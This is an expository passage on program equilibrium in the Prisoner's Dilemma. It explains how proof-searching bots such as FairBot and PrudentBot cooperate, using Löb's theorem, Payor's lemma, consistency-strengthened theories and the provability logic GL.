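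If FairBot cooperated with DefectBot, it would have found a finite proof that DefectBot cooperates. That proof and the short proof that DefectBot defects would together form a contradiction in PA that anyone could check. We should therefore be exactly as confident that FairBot defects against DefectBot as we are that PA is consistent.

### Which checks on an opponent this affects

When a search succeeds, PA can always prove that it does, by condition 1. When a search through all PA proofs fails, PA can never prove that it does. A program that looks for PA proofs about its opponent can therefore confirm moves that follow from a successful search, but not moves that follow from a failed one:

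| Fact about an opponent | What makes it true | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot defects against DefectBot | the two texts differ | yes |
| FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot | a search succeeds | yes |
| TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot | a search succeeds | yes |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | a search fails | no |
| TrollBot defects against FairBot | a search fails | no |

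CliqueBot's defection is easy to prove because it depends only on comparing two finite texts. A search with a fixed limit on proof length is also finite, so if the search fails, PA can prove that it does by checking every candidate, although that proof may be very long.

Programs that simulate their opponents can also be easier to check. Oesterheld's randomized program cooperates with probability ε without simulating anything, and PA alone can prove that it defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld represents the random choice by an infinite string of random bits. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program cooperates when the first n bits are all 0. Otherwise it runs DefectBot, which returns D, and it defects too. The proof only has to check the 2ⁿ possible values of the first n bits, and it doesn't have to show that any proof search fails.

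The moves in the table that PA cannot prove are all defections because FairBot and TrollBot defect when their searches fail. Let R be a program that instead cooperates when its search fails, and defects if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. R cooperates with CooperateBot because PA has no proof that CooperateBot defects. But PA cannot prove that R cooperates, since that would mean proving that R's search fails.

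This limit decides the game between FairBot and R. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that R cooperates. R cooperates only if its own search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails, so FairBot finds no proof and defects. R defects only if it finds a PA proof that FairBot defects. FairBot does defect, but only because its search fails, so PA cannot prove this either. R therefore finds no proof and cooperates, which gives FairBot 3 and R 0.

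## How do two proof-searching programs cooperate without proving their searches sound?

Unlike R's cooperation, FairBot's depends on a successful search, and when a search succeeds, PA can prove that it does. But when two FairBots meet, each is looking for a proof about the other's search, so it isn't obvious that either will find one.

### FairBot against itself

Let γ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, PA proves

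γ ↔ □γ.

This equivalence is consistent with mutual cooperation, in which PA proves γ and the search succeeds. It seems equally consistent with mutual defection, in which PA has no proof of γ and the search fails.

γ is equivalent to its own provability, which makes it a Henkin sentence, and Löb's theorem settles which outcome occurs. PA proves □γ → γ, because this is one half of the equivalence. By Löb's theorem PA therefore proves γ. FairBot's search finds a proof, and both copies cooperate and get 2.

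In the post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire traces the algorithm to a 2010 post by Slepnev on the forum LessWrong. Slepnev's version searched only for proofs below a large fixed length. Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such programs also cooperate with themselves if the limit is high enough.

If PA is sound, two FairBots form a program equilibrium. A player who replaced one of them could gain only by defecting while the other FairBot cooperates, for a payoff of 3. This cannot happen because FairBot is unexploitable.

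### Two different implementations

The short proof relies on the two players running the same program, so that a single sentence describes both moves. Barasz and colleagues call this a "tidy logical accident" and give a second proof that doesn't require the programs to be identical. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two separately written versions of FairBot. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

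| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | the code of the two programs |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | conditions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | line 4, Löb's theorem |

By line 1, FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A, and FairBot₁ cooperates if PA proves B. So if both searches succeed, both programs cooperate, which is line 2. Line 3 holds because adding one line to a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A, and adding a different line gives a proof of B. By line 4, if PA proves that both programs cooperate, then they do. Löb's theorem then lets us drop the condition and conclude that both programs cooperate.

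Adding a step to the proof of line 5 gives the proof of B that FairBot₁ needs. FairBot₂ gets a proof of A in the same way. The full proof includes the proof of Löb's theorem for this case, which uses a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if PA proves Ψ, then both programs cooperate". The proof is finite and can be checked without running either program, so it avoids the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other.

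The table uses only the part of each program's definition that covers a successful search. The rule to defect when the search fails protects FairBot from exploitation but does not contribute to reaching cooperation.

### Where the reflection step comes from

Line 4 is a reflection sentence, and PA proves very few of those. It doesn't prove □δ → δ, where δ is "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", because that would require PA to prove its own consistency. PA can prove line 4 because the programs' code makes it true. If a proof of A ∧ B exists, both programs find the proofs they are searching for and play C, which makes A ∧ B true.

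□γ → γ holds whether or not PA is reliable. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both δ and γ. DefectBot would still defect, so □δ → δ would be false. But FairBot would find the proof of γ and cooperate with itself, so □γ → γ would still be true.

Löb's theorem has so far appeared only as a limit on reflection, but *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post on two routes to cooperation, describes a positive use for it. If we arrange for a desirable sentence x to follow provably from □x, as FairBot's code does, the theorem gives a proof of x, and the arrangement then makes x true.

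When two FairBots meet, even their programmers don't need to assume that PA is sound. A proof of A ∧ B exists, so both searches succeed and both programs return C.

### Why the outcome is cooperation

The same argument can't be used to prove mutual defection. It would have to start from "if PA proves that we defect, then we defect", which is not available for FairBot. FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that the opponent cooperates only if PA is consistent, and, as LaVictoire explains, PA can't prove that it contains no contradiction.

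The missing premise is again Con(PA). PA refutes ¬γ, because it proves γ, so it cannot prove □¬γ → ¬γ.

Barasz and colleagues attribute the result to the programs' "positive criterion for action", meaning that finding a proof triggers cooperation. The outcome reverses if finding a proof triggers defection instead. R, the program from the game with FairBot above, defects if PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Let ρ be the sentence "R defects against R". Then PA proves ρ ↔ □ρ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves ρ. Two copies of R therefore defect against each other and get 1 each, even though R looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default.

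### How far the programs may differ

CliqueBot stops cooperating if a player changes a single character. The argument for FairBot depends only on what PA can prove about the two programs, so their texts can have almost nothing in common. They can be written in different programming languages or use different schemes for turning sentences into Gödel numbers, as long as PA can prove the implications in line 1.

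They can even search different theories. Suppose FairBot₁ searches a theory T and FairBot₂ searches a theory U, and both theories contain PA. The code now gives □_T B → A and □_U A → B. PA proves that every theorem of PA is also a theorem of T and of U, so it proves

□(A ∧ B) → (□_T B ∧ □_U A),

and therefore □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Löb's theorem for PA then gives a PA proof of A ∧ B. That proof is also a proof in T and in U, so both searches find one.

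Barasz and colleagues state the general requirement in terms of a shared base theory S, which here is PA. Löb's theorem must hold for S, both of the theories searched must prove everything S proves, and S must be able to prove that they do.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if the theories they search contradict each other. A FairBot that searches PA+¬Con(PA) cooperates with one that searches PA+1, although the first theory has an axiom that PA is inconsistent and the second has an axiom that PA is consistent. The proof of A ∧ B needs neither axiom, so the false axiom that lets other opponents exploit the first FairBot does no harm in this game.

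According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, the difference between two theories that a player trusts about equally can still determine whether this kind of cooperation succeeds. PrudentBot, for example, also requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. A FairBot that searches PA+1 defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 does not prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against that FairBot but cooperates with the original one.

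### Payor's lemma

A shorter route to cooperation uses a lemma by James Payor, which appeared in Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023):

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | propositional logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, conditions 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
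| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4, condition 1 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma then assumes that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. By line 2, a group that verifiably cooperates is verifiably trustworthy. It follows that the group is trustworthy (line 4), can verify this (line 5), and therefore cooperates (line 6).

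The proof of Löb's theorem needs the self-referential sentence Ψ, and condition 3 to get from □Ψ to □□Ψ. Payor's proof uses neither. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds even in the weakest of the standard modal logics. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. However, programs that satisfy the lemma's assumption still have to refer to their own behaviour.

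For provability in PA, the lemma gives no results beyond those of Löb's theorem. PA proves that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x. Line 2 shows that □x implies □(□x → x), and the converse is Löb's theorem formalized in PA. The lemma's assumption is therefore equivalent to □x → x, the assumption of Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma might not both hold if □ meant something like "is very probable". Someone can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely, so a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem looks hopeless. *Comparing Payor & Löb* presents Payor's lemma as a better candidate for this setting, but does not give a decision procedure for it.

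### Programs built on the lemma

Critch applies Payor's lemma to groups of programs. Take three programs, each of which may search its own extension of PA. Let E be the sentence "all three cooperate", and let □_E φ mean that all three theories prove φ. Each program cooperates if its theory proves □_E E → E. If all three searches succeed, all three programs cooperate, so □_E(□_E E → E) → E holds. This is the lemma's assumption with □_E in place of □. Conditions 1 and 2 also hold for □_E, so PA proves E.

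Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives a version for two players. A and B now stand for the cooperation of two programs with these rules:

- The first program cooperates if PA proves □A → B.
- The second program cooperates if PA proves A.

The second rule is a FairBot's, and PA can prove □A → B directly from it. The first program is searching for a proof of this statement, so it finds one and cooperates. PA can prove that this search succeeds, so it proves A, and the second program cooperates too. The argument takes a few lines and needs no special theorem, because the first program only needs a proof that the second would cooperate if the first's cooperation were provable.

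For larger groups, Payor has every member cooperate if PA proves a shared sentence X, where X is equivalent to □(□X → everyone cooperates). PA can prove from the members' code that □X → everyone cooperates, so X is true and provable, and everyone cooperates. He warns that centralizing the decision like this invites manipulation when verification is unreliable.

Both players can also use the first rule, so that each program cooperates exactly when PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". This program makes the same move as the original FairBot against every opponent, though *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a 2026 post, presents it as a new kind of FairBot. Let A be the statement that the program cooperates and B the statement that its opponent does, so that A ↔ □(□A → B).

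- If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so the program cooperates. This gives □B → A.
- If the program cooperates, PA proves □A → B. PA also proves that the search succeeded, so it proves A, and hence □A. Together these give a proof of B, so A → □B.

Hence PA proves A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. A comment under Critch's post had already derived this equivalence to show that no opponent exploits the program. *Is there only one FairBot?* adds that Slepnev's rule, which searches for a proof that both players make the same move, is also equivalent. But other programs share FairBot's main properties without being equivalent to it. A commenter on that post describes one that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem and is unexploitable if PA is sound.

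Payor had hoped to prove results that don't follow from Löb's theorem, but conceded that the core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". He could also derive the theorem by the same method. He later wrote that he still thought his constructions were better founded, though he had no good explanation for why.

### Could a contradiction come first?

The implication □A → B is true whenever □A is false, whatever B is. A reader of Critch's post objected that such a program would therefore cooperate if it could prove that no proof of its cooperation exists. That would be a reason to cooperate with DefectBot. The reply was that PA never proves a sentence unprovable, so this case does not arise. This reply works only if the search is unlimited, since PA can prove that no proof up to a given length exists.

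*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* raises a related implementation problem for a program that searches for proofs about the consequences of each of its actions and acts on the first proof it finds. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and the program's move would depend on which proof it found first. So a proof that the program makes the right move under every search order has to assume that PA is consistent.

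The same author gives a partial answer. Once the search order is fixed, anyone can run the program and see what it does. If PA is consistent, no conflicting proof exists.

FairBot avoids the problem when it cooperates, because only a proof of its opponent's cooperation affects its move, and a contradiction in PA would only give it another way to find one. It does not avoid the problem when it defects. The 2026 post expresses surprise that proving its program defects against DefectBot requires a consistency assumption, but this follows from the program's equivalence to FairBot.

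### FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot but would get 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that people readily "defect" against things that cannot predict them, in reply to the view that FairBot is behaving decently towards a trusting opponent. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the patient in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus as CooperateBot, and "cooperating" would mean going out and infecting one's friends. LaVictoire adds that if a player cares about the other party's welfare, the payoffs may no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

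Barasz and colleagues prove that a cleverer rule cannot correct the fault if a program X's action still depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent plays against X. Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA proves that FairBot's search succeeds and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since PA proves the same thing about how both opponents play against X, X cooperates with both.

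To tell CooperateBot and FairBot apart, X has to examine how they play against a third program. DefectBot is a natural choice, because CooperateBot cooperates with it and FairBot does not. But PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so a program that makes this check needs a stronger theory.

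## How does PrudentBot use a stronger theory to check its opponent?

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot, checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot, and it searches for that proof in PA+1, the theory that adds the axiom Con(PA) to PA:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D": return C
    else: return D
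```

The first check is the same as FairBot's. The second is there to catch opponents, such as CooperateBot, that would cooperate whatever PrudentBot did.

It was not obvious that such a program existed. In the post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire recalls an earlier candidate, Masquerade, which did almost everything the group wanted but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until two of its members had written software that calculates the outcomes of such games.

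### Both checks in PA

A simpler design would search PA for both proofs. Call this program SingleBot, so that PA proves

SingleBot(X) ↔ □X(SingleBot) ∧ □¬X(DefectBot).

Barasz and colleagues remark that such a variant cannot cooperate with itself. Let σ be the sentence "SingleBot cooperates with SingleBot". The reason is then as follows:

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SingleBot(DefectBot) ↔ □⊥ | PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates" |
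| 2 | ¬SingleBot(DefectBot) ↔ Con(PA) | line 1, with both sides negated |
| 3 | □¬SingleBot(DefectBot) ↔ □Con(PA) | line 2, conditions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □Con(PA) ↔ □⊥ | Gödel's second theorem, proved inside PA |
| 5 | σ ↔ (□σ ∧ □⊥) | definition of SingleBot, lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | σ ↔ □⊥ | a contradiction proves everything, including σ |

SingleBot passes the second check against its copy only if PA proves that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, but only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. By line 6, the two copies cooperate only if PA is inconsistent, so they defect and get 1 each. SingleBot also defects against FairBot, because FairBot's move against DefectBot depends on Con(PA) in the same way.

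Löb's theorem does not help here because it requires a PA proof of □σ → σ, and a proof of σ satisfies only the first of SingleBot's two checks. By line 6, that implication is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent.

SingleBot can still cooperate with some opponents, such as a program that returns D if its opponent's text matches DefectBot's and C otherwise. PA can prove both moves that SingleBot checks, because neither depends on a failed proof search.

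### The second check in PA+1

The extra axiom of PA+1 is the premise that SingleBot lacked. Any proof of φ in PA+1 can be rewritten as a PA proof of "if PA is consistent, then φ", and the reverse is also possible. PrudentBot's definition therefore needs only the provability formula for PA:

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(Con(PA) → ¬X(DefectBot)).

Theorem 3.2 of Barasz and colleagues states that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot makes the same first check as FairBot, and this check makes both unexploitable.

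For the game with FairBot, let A be the sentence "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B the sentence "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Con(PA) → ¬FairBot(DefectBot) | FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥ |
| 2 | □(Con(PA) → ¬FairBot(DefectBot)) | line 1, condition 1 |
| 3 | A ↔ □B | definition of PrudentBot, line 2 |
| 4 | B ↔ □A | definition of FairBot |
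| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | line 5, Löb's theorem |

Line 2 is the key step. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that would require proving that a search through PA's own proofs fails. But PA can prove that PA+1 proves this, because PA can confirm any successful search through the proofs of PA+1. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot's second check passes, which leaves only the first check in line 3. The rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots.

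The same argument applies to two PrudentBots. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA proves that PA+1 proves this. If γ now stands for "PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot", PA proves γ ↔ □γ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves γ.

Although PrudentBot searches PA+1, the final proof of cooperation is in PA. A FairBot that searches only PA can therefore find a proof that PrudentBot cooperates with it. Two PrudentBots, or a PrudentBot and a FairBot, also form a program equilibrium, because no opponent can get a payoff above 2 against either program.

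Oesterheld adapts the second check to programs that randomize. His PrudentBot searches for a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. His randomized program cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, so it defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate and get 2 each. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1 + 2ε on average, while the randomized program gets 1 − ε. A PrudentBot with θ = 1 therefore defects against the randomized program whenever ε is above zero, however small.

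### Why CooperateBot fails the check

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first check because PA proves that it cooperates with everyone. The second check requires a proof in PA+1 that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 extends PA, so it proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PA+1 is consistent, so the search fails and PrudentBot defects, getting 3 where FairBot gets 2.

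PrudentBot can make this move without proving that it will. A program that wanted to predict the move would need a theory stronger than PA+1, because PA proves

¬PrudentBot(CooperateBot) ↔ Con(PA+1).

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot exactly when PA+1 is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. PA+2 has that consistency as an axiom, so it proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PA+1 is enough to prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because DefectBot fails PrudentBot's first check, which searches for a proof in PA. CooperateBot fails only the second check, which searches for a proof in PA+1.

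One possible objection to PrudentBot is that it judges its opponent by a game the opponent is not playing. *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a program that also uses a weak and a strong theory but refers only to the game being played. According to the paper, this program cooperates with copies of itself, defects against CooperateBot and is never exploited. However, it cooperates with only some FairBots. This is consistent with the theorem that a program which considers only how the opponent plays against it cannot provably cooperate with the original FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot.

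### What could go wrong with the extra axiom

PrudentBot acts on proofs from PA+1, which adds an axiom that PA cannot prove. But a false theorem in the second check could not get PrudentBot exploited, because PrudentBot cooperates only if the first check also succeeds, and that check uses only proofs from PA.

If the programmer chose some other theory T for the second check and T turned out to be inconsistent, T would prove that every opponent defects against DefectBot. The second check would then always pass, and PrudentBot would play exactly like FairBot. It would cooperate with CooperateBot and get 2 instead of 3, but it would never get 0 as long as PA is sound. A mistake in the first theory is much worse. For example, the FairBot that searches PA+¬Con(PA) got 0 against an opponent that always defects.

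This asymmetry supports a remark by Barasz and colleagues that the second check may use PA+n with a much larger n. They write that this gives PrudentBot more potential cooperators without sacrificing safety.

Let PrudentBot(m, n) be the version of PrudentBot that searches PA+m for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+n for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The original is PrudentBot(0, 1), and SingleBot is PrudentBot(0, 0). PA proves that PrudentBot(m, n) defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+m is consistent. For another bot of this kind to cooperate with PrudentBot(m, n), its second theory must therefore prove Con(PA+m), so that theory must be at least PA+(m+1).

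A coauthor of the paper by Barasz and colleagues commented on the post announcing it that two such programs cooperate exactly when the theory in each program's second check proves the consistency of the theory in the other's first check. PrudentBot(0, 100) therefore cooperates with both the original PrudentBot and PrudentBot(99, 1000). The original defects against PrudentBot(1, 2) because PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. It also defects against a FairBot that searches PA+1, as noted in the previous section, while PrudentBot(0, 2) would cooperate with that FairBot.

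The rule favours a weak first theory and a strong second one, because raising m makes a program harder for others to check and raising n makes it better at checking others. The same author would submit a PrudentBot with PA in the first check and PA+N in the second, for some large N, and sees no simple downside. Another commenter proposed using standard set theory, perhaps with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Someone replied, agreeing that this would be even better in practice, but it lies outside the provability logic that the paper uses.

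### A solution, or the same problem one level up?

PA+1 is arguably a solution because anyone who relies on PA already believes Con(PA). The argument that FairBot is unexploitable depends on PA being sound. A sound theory is consistent, so Con(PA) is true and PA+1 is also sound. PA+1 is therefore consistent, which makes PA+2 sound, and so on for every PA+n. A programmer who trusts FairBot takes on no new risk by searching for proofs in these theories.

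The argument needs PA to be sound, though, because PA's consistency alone does not imply that PA+1 is consistent. A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency. If PA did so, PA+1 would be inconsistent and PrudentBot would cooperate with CooperateBot.

This arguably relocates the problem, because the program still can't use the programmer's belief. Like PA, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. A program that reasons in PA+1 about searches through PA+1 therefore has the same problem SingleBot had, and the extra axiom doesn't help.

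PrudentBot avoids this problem because checking how a copy of itself treats DefectBot doesn't depend on the result of a search through PA+1. The copy defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof in PA fails, and PrudentBot runs the check in PA+1, which can prove that this search fails.

Suppose a player wants to cooperate only with programs that, like PrudentBot, defect against CooperateBot. Let StrictBot(n) cooperate with X when PA proves that X cooperates with StrictBot(n) and PA+n proves that X defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues do not discuss this program, but its behaviour follows from the definitions. StrictBot(2) and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, because PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

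Two copies of StrictBot(n) defect against each other, however large n is. CooperateBot always passes StrictBot's first check, so StrictBot(n) defects against CooperateBot only because its search through PA+n fails. PA proves that this defection is equivalent to Con(PA+n). Each copy therefore searches PA+n for a proof of Con(PA+n), which does not exist. Raising n does not help because the search must then prove the consistency of the stronger theory it uses.

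The extra axiom solves PrudentBot's problem but would not solve StrictBot's. PrudentBot needs a theory only one step stronger than PA, so it doesn't matter here that PA+1 only shifts the required trust to a stronger theory. That objection is correct about proof searches in general.

### Adding consistency axioms without end

Moving up through the theories PA+n does not overcome every such limit, because some actions cannot be predicted in any of them. Barasz and colleagues construct one using PA+ω, the theory that contains the axioms of PA+n for every n. Let X be a formula such that, for every opponent Y, X(Y) is equivalent to "PA+ω is consistent".

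This sentence is true, so X cooperates with everyone. But if some PA+n proved it, PA+ω would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. No PA+n refutes it either, because all of them are sound. FairBot therefore finds no proof that X cooperates, whichever PA+n it searches. It defects only because this search fails, but defecting is the right move against X and earns it 3. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs they care about do not have this problem, and that versions with limited searches always return an answer in finite time.

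The theory PA+(ω+1) extends PA+ω with an axiom stating that PA+ω is consistent. It therefore predicts X, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939 and showed that for every true sentence of the form "every number passes this check", some theory at stage ω+1 proves it. The statement that a given search never succeeds has this form, so his theorem applies to every failed proof search.

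This apparent way around Gödel's theorem depends on how one describes the axioms of stage ω. Given a sentence φ of the form Turing considered, a program can list the axioms of PA+0, PA+1, PA+2 and so on while checking φ for 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program finds a counterexample, it adds one more axiom, stating that the theory it is listing is consistent.

If φ is true, the program never finds a counterexample and lists exactly the axioms of PA+ω. If φ is false, the listed theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the listed theory is consistent, then φ. The next stage adds the consistency of the listed theory as an axiom, so it proves φ.

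The proof is correct, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't already know φ. The reason for accepting the new axiom was that PA+ω is consistent. Applying that reason requires knowing that the program lists the axioms of PA+ω and nothing else, and therefore that it never finds a counterexample to φ.

Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 by adding reflection axioms instead of consistency axioms. For each formula φ(x), his next theory has an axiom stating that φ holds of every number for which the previous theory proves it. He obtained every true sentence of arithmetic by continuing far enough past ω. This again requires choosing the right descriptions of the stages, and no program can make that choice for every sentence. If one could, it would list all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, contradicting Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

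Each new axiom lets a program that searches proofs settle games that the previous theory left open. A programmer can choose in advance a theory strong enough for a known set of opponents, but no theory in the sequence is strong enough for every possible opponent.

### Should a program defect against CooperateBot?

PrudentBot's second check is worth making only if defecting against CooperateBot is right. Barasz and colleagues also argue for defecting with the example of the cold virus, which they call facetious but "not entirely spurious". It isn't always clear what counts as an agent, since things from viruses to governments seem goal-directed. Under a broad enough description, almost any of them could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire argues in the announcement that you don't want a program to make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

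They acknowledge that a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly would be different, and that one might then negotiate with it.

The payoff table supports them in a single game. The objection is that other programs may respond to how a program treats CooperateBot. A commenter on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues describes a series of programs called PsTitTatBot, short for "pseudo tit-for-tat". PsTitTatBot[0] is CooperateBot. For N above 0, PsTitTatBot[N] simulates its opponent playing against PsTitTatBot[N−1] and copies the opponent's move.

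PrudentBot defects against level 0 and gets 3. Level 1 copies that defection, so PrudentBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. The same happens at every higher level. FairBot cooperates with level 0 and therefore with all the others. If a player meets each level from 0 to N once, PrudentBot gets 3 + N in total and FairBot gets 2 + 2N. The totals are equal at N = 1, and FairBot is ahead for any larger N.

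The reply in that discussion treats PsTitTatBot as another program that punishes an opponent for playing correctly against someone else. Such programs exist for any policy, since someone can always write one that rewards CooperateBots and punishes PrudentBots, or the reverse. The commenter would keep defecting unless the higher levels were more common than plain CooperateBots, which occur naturally.

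The commenter agreed about CooperateBot but not about PsTitTatBot[630], because a program playing against that bot should seriously consider that it is inside someone's simulation. Another participant made the same point with two programs. BabyBear can play in any way, and MamaBear cooperates with a player exactly when that player cooperates with BabyBear. Whether to exploit BabyBear then depends on how many MamaBears there are, which is an empirical question that a program can't settle by proof in any theory in the tower above PA.

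## How does provability logic calculate what such programs do?

Each match so far has needed its own proof. The match between two FairBots needed Löb's theorem, PrudentBot needed a consistency axiom, and the outcome of FairBot against R depended on two failed searches. But the rules of all these programs contain only "PA proves" and the ordinary logical connectives. For programs of that kind, a short mechanical calculation gives the outcome.

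### The logic GL

The calculation uses Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, which stand for sentences, together with the usual connectives, the false sentence ⊥, the true sentence ⊤ and the box □. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, give these axioms, for all formulas A and B:

- every tautology of propositional logic
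- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □A → □□A
- □(□A → A) → □A

One rule lets us infer B from A and A → B, and the other lets us infer □A from A. The third axiom follows from the others, but Saitou and Noguchi include it because deriving it is tedious.

Every item on the list corresponds to a fact about PA. The second and third axioms are conditions 2 and 3 on provability, the fourth is Löb's theorem as proved in PA, and the rule from A to □A is condition 1. So if GL proves a formula and we replace its letters with any sentences of arithmetic, PA proves the result. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that GL proves a formula if PA proves every sentence obtained from it this way. Saitou and Noguchi have checked Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

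Reflection, □A → A, is not on the list, and adding it as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. The second rule would turn it into □(□A → A), the fourth axiom would then give □A, and reflection would give A. The logic would therefore prove every A, including ⊥.

### Modal agents and their rank

Barasz and colleagues call a program X a modal agent if a GL formula φ fixes its move against every opponent Z, so that PA proves

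X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

The inputs to φ are Z's moves against X and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, Y₁ to Yₙ. Every input must appear inside a box, because X's move can depend only on what is provable about Z. Logicians call such a formula fully modalized.

An agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions no third parties, and rank k if all its third parties have rank below k. This rules out a regress in which two agents each refer to the other.

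| Program | Its move against Z | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □Z(FairBot) | 0 |
| R | ¬□¬Z(R) | 0 |
| TrollBot | □Z(DefectBot) | 1 |
| SingleBot | □Z(SingleBot) ∧ □¬Z(DefectBot) | 1 |
| PrudentBot | □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)) | 1 |

An agent's rank does not measure the strength of the theory it searches. A FairBot that searches PA+1 has the formula □(¬□⊥ → Z(FairBot)), and it also has rank 0. *Modal combat*, an article in the online mathematics encyclopedia Arbital, instead defines rank as the greatest number of nested boxes in the formula. The ordinary FairBot has rank 1 by that definition.

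A modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that PA proves to behave alike, even if their source code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its own text and defects against a rewritten copy.

### Why each match has exactly one outcome

When two modal agents X and Y meet, X's move A depends on Y's move B, and B depends on A. Replacing B in X's formula with Y's formula gives an equivalence of the form A ↔ φ(A).

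Without boxes, an equation like this can have no solution or more than one. If X copied Y's actual move and Y did the opposite of X's actual move, A would be equivalent to ¬A, and no pair of moves would fit. If both programs copied, A would be equivalent to A, and two outcomes would fit. With boxes, neither problem arises. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* states the theorem for a formula φ(p) in which p is the only letter and every p is inside a box. There is then a sentence H with no letters, only ⊥, connectives and boxes, such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H). Logicians call H a fixed point of φ.

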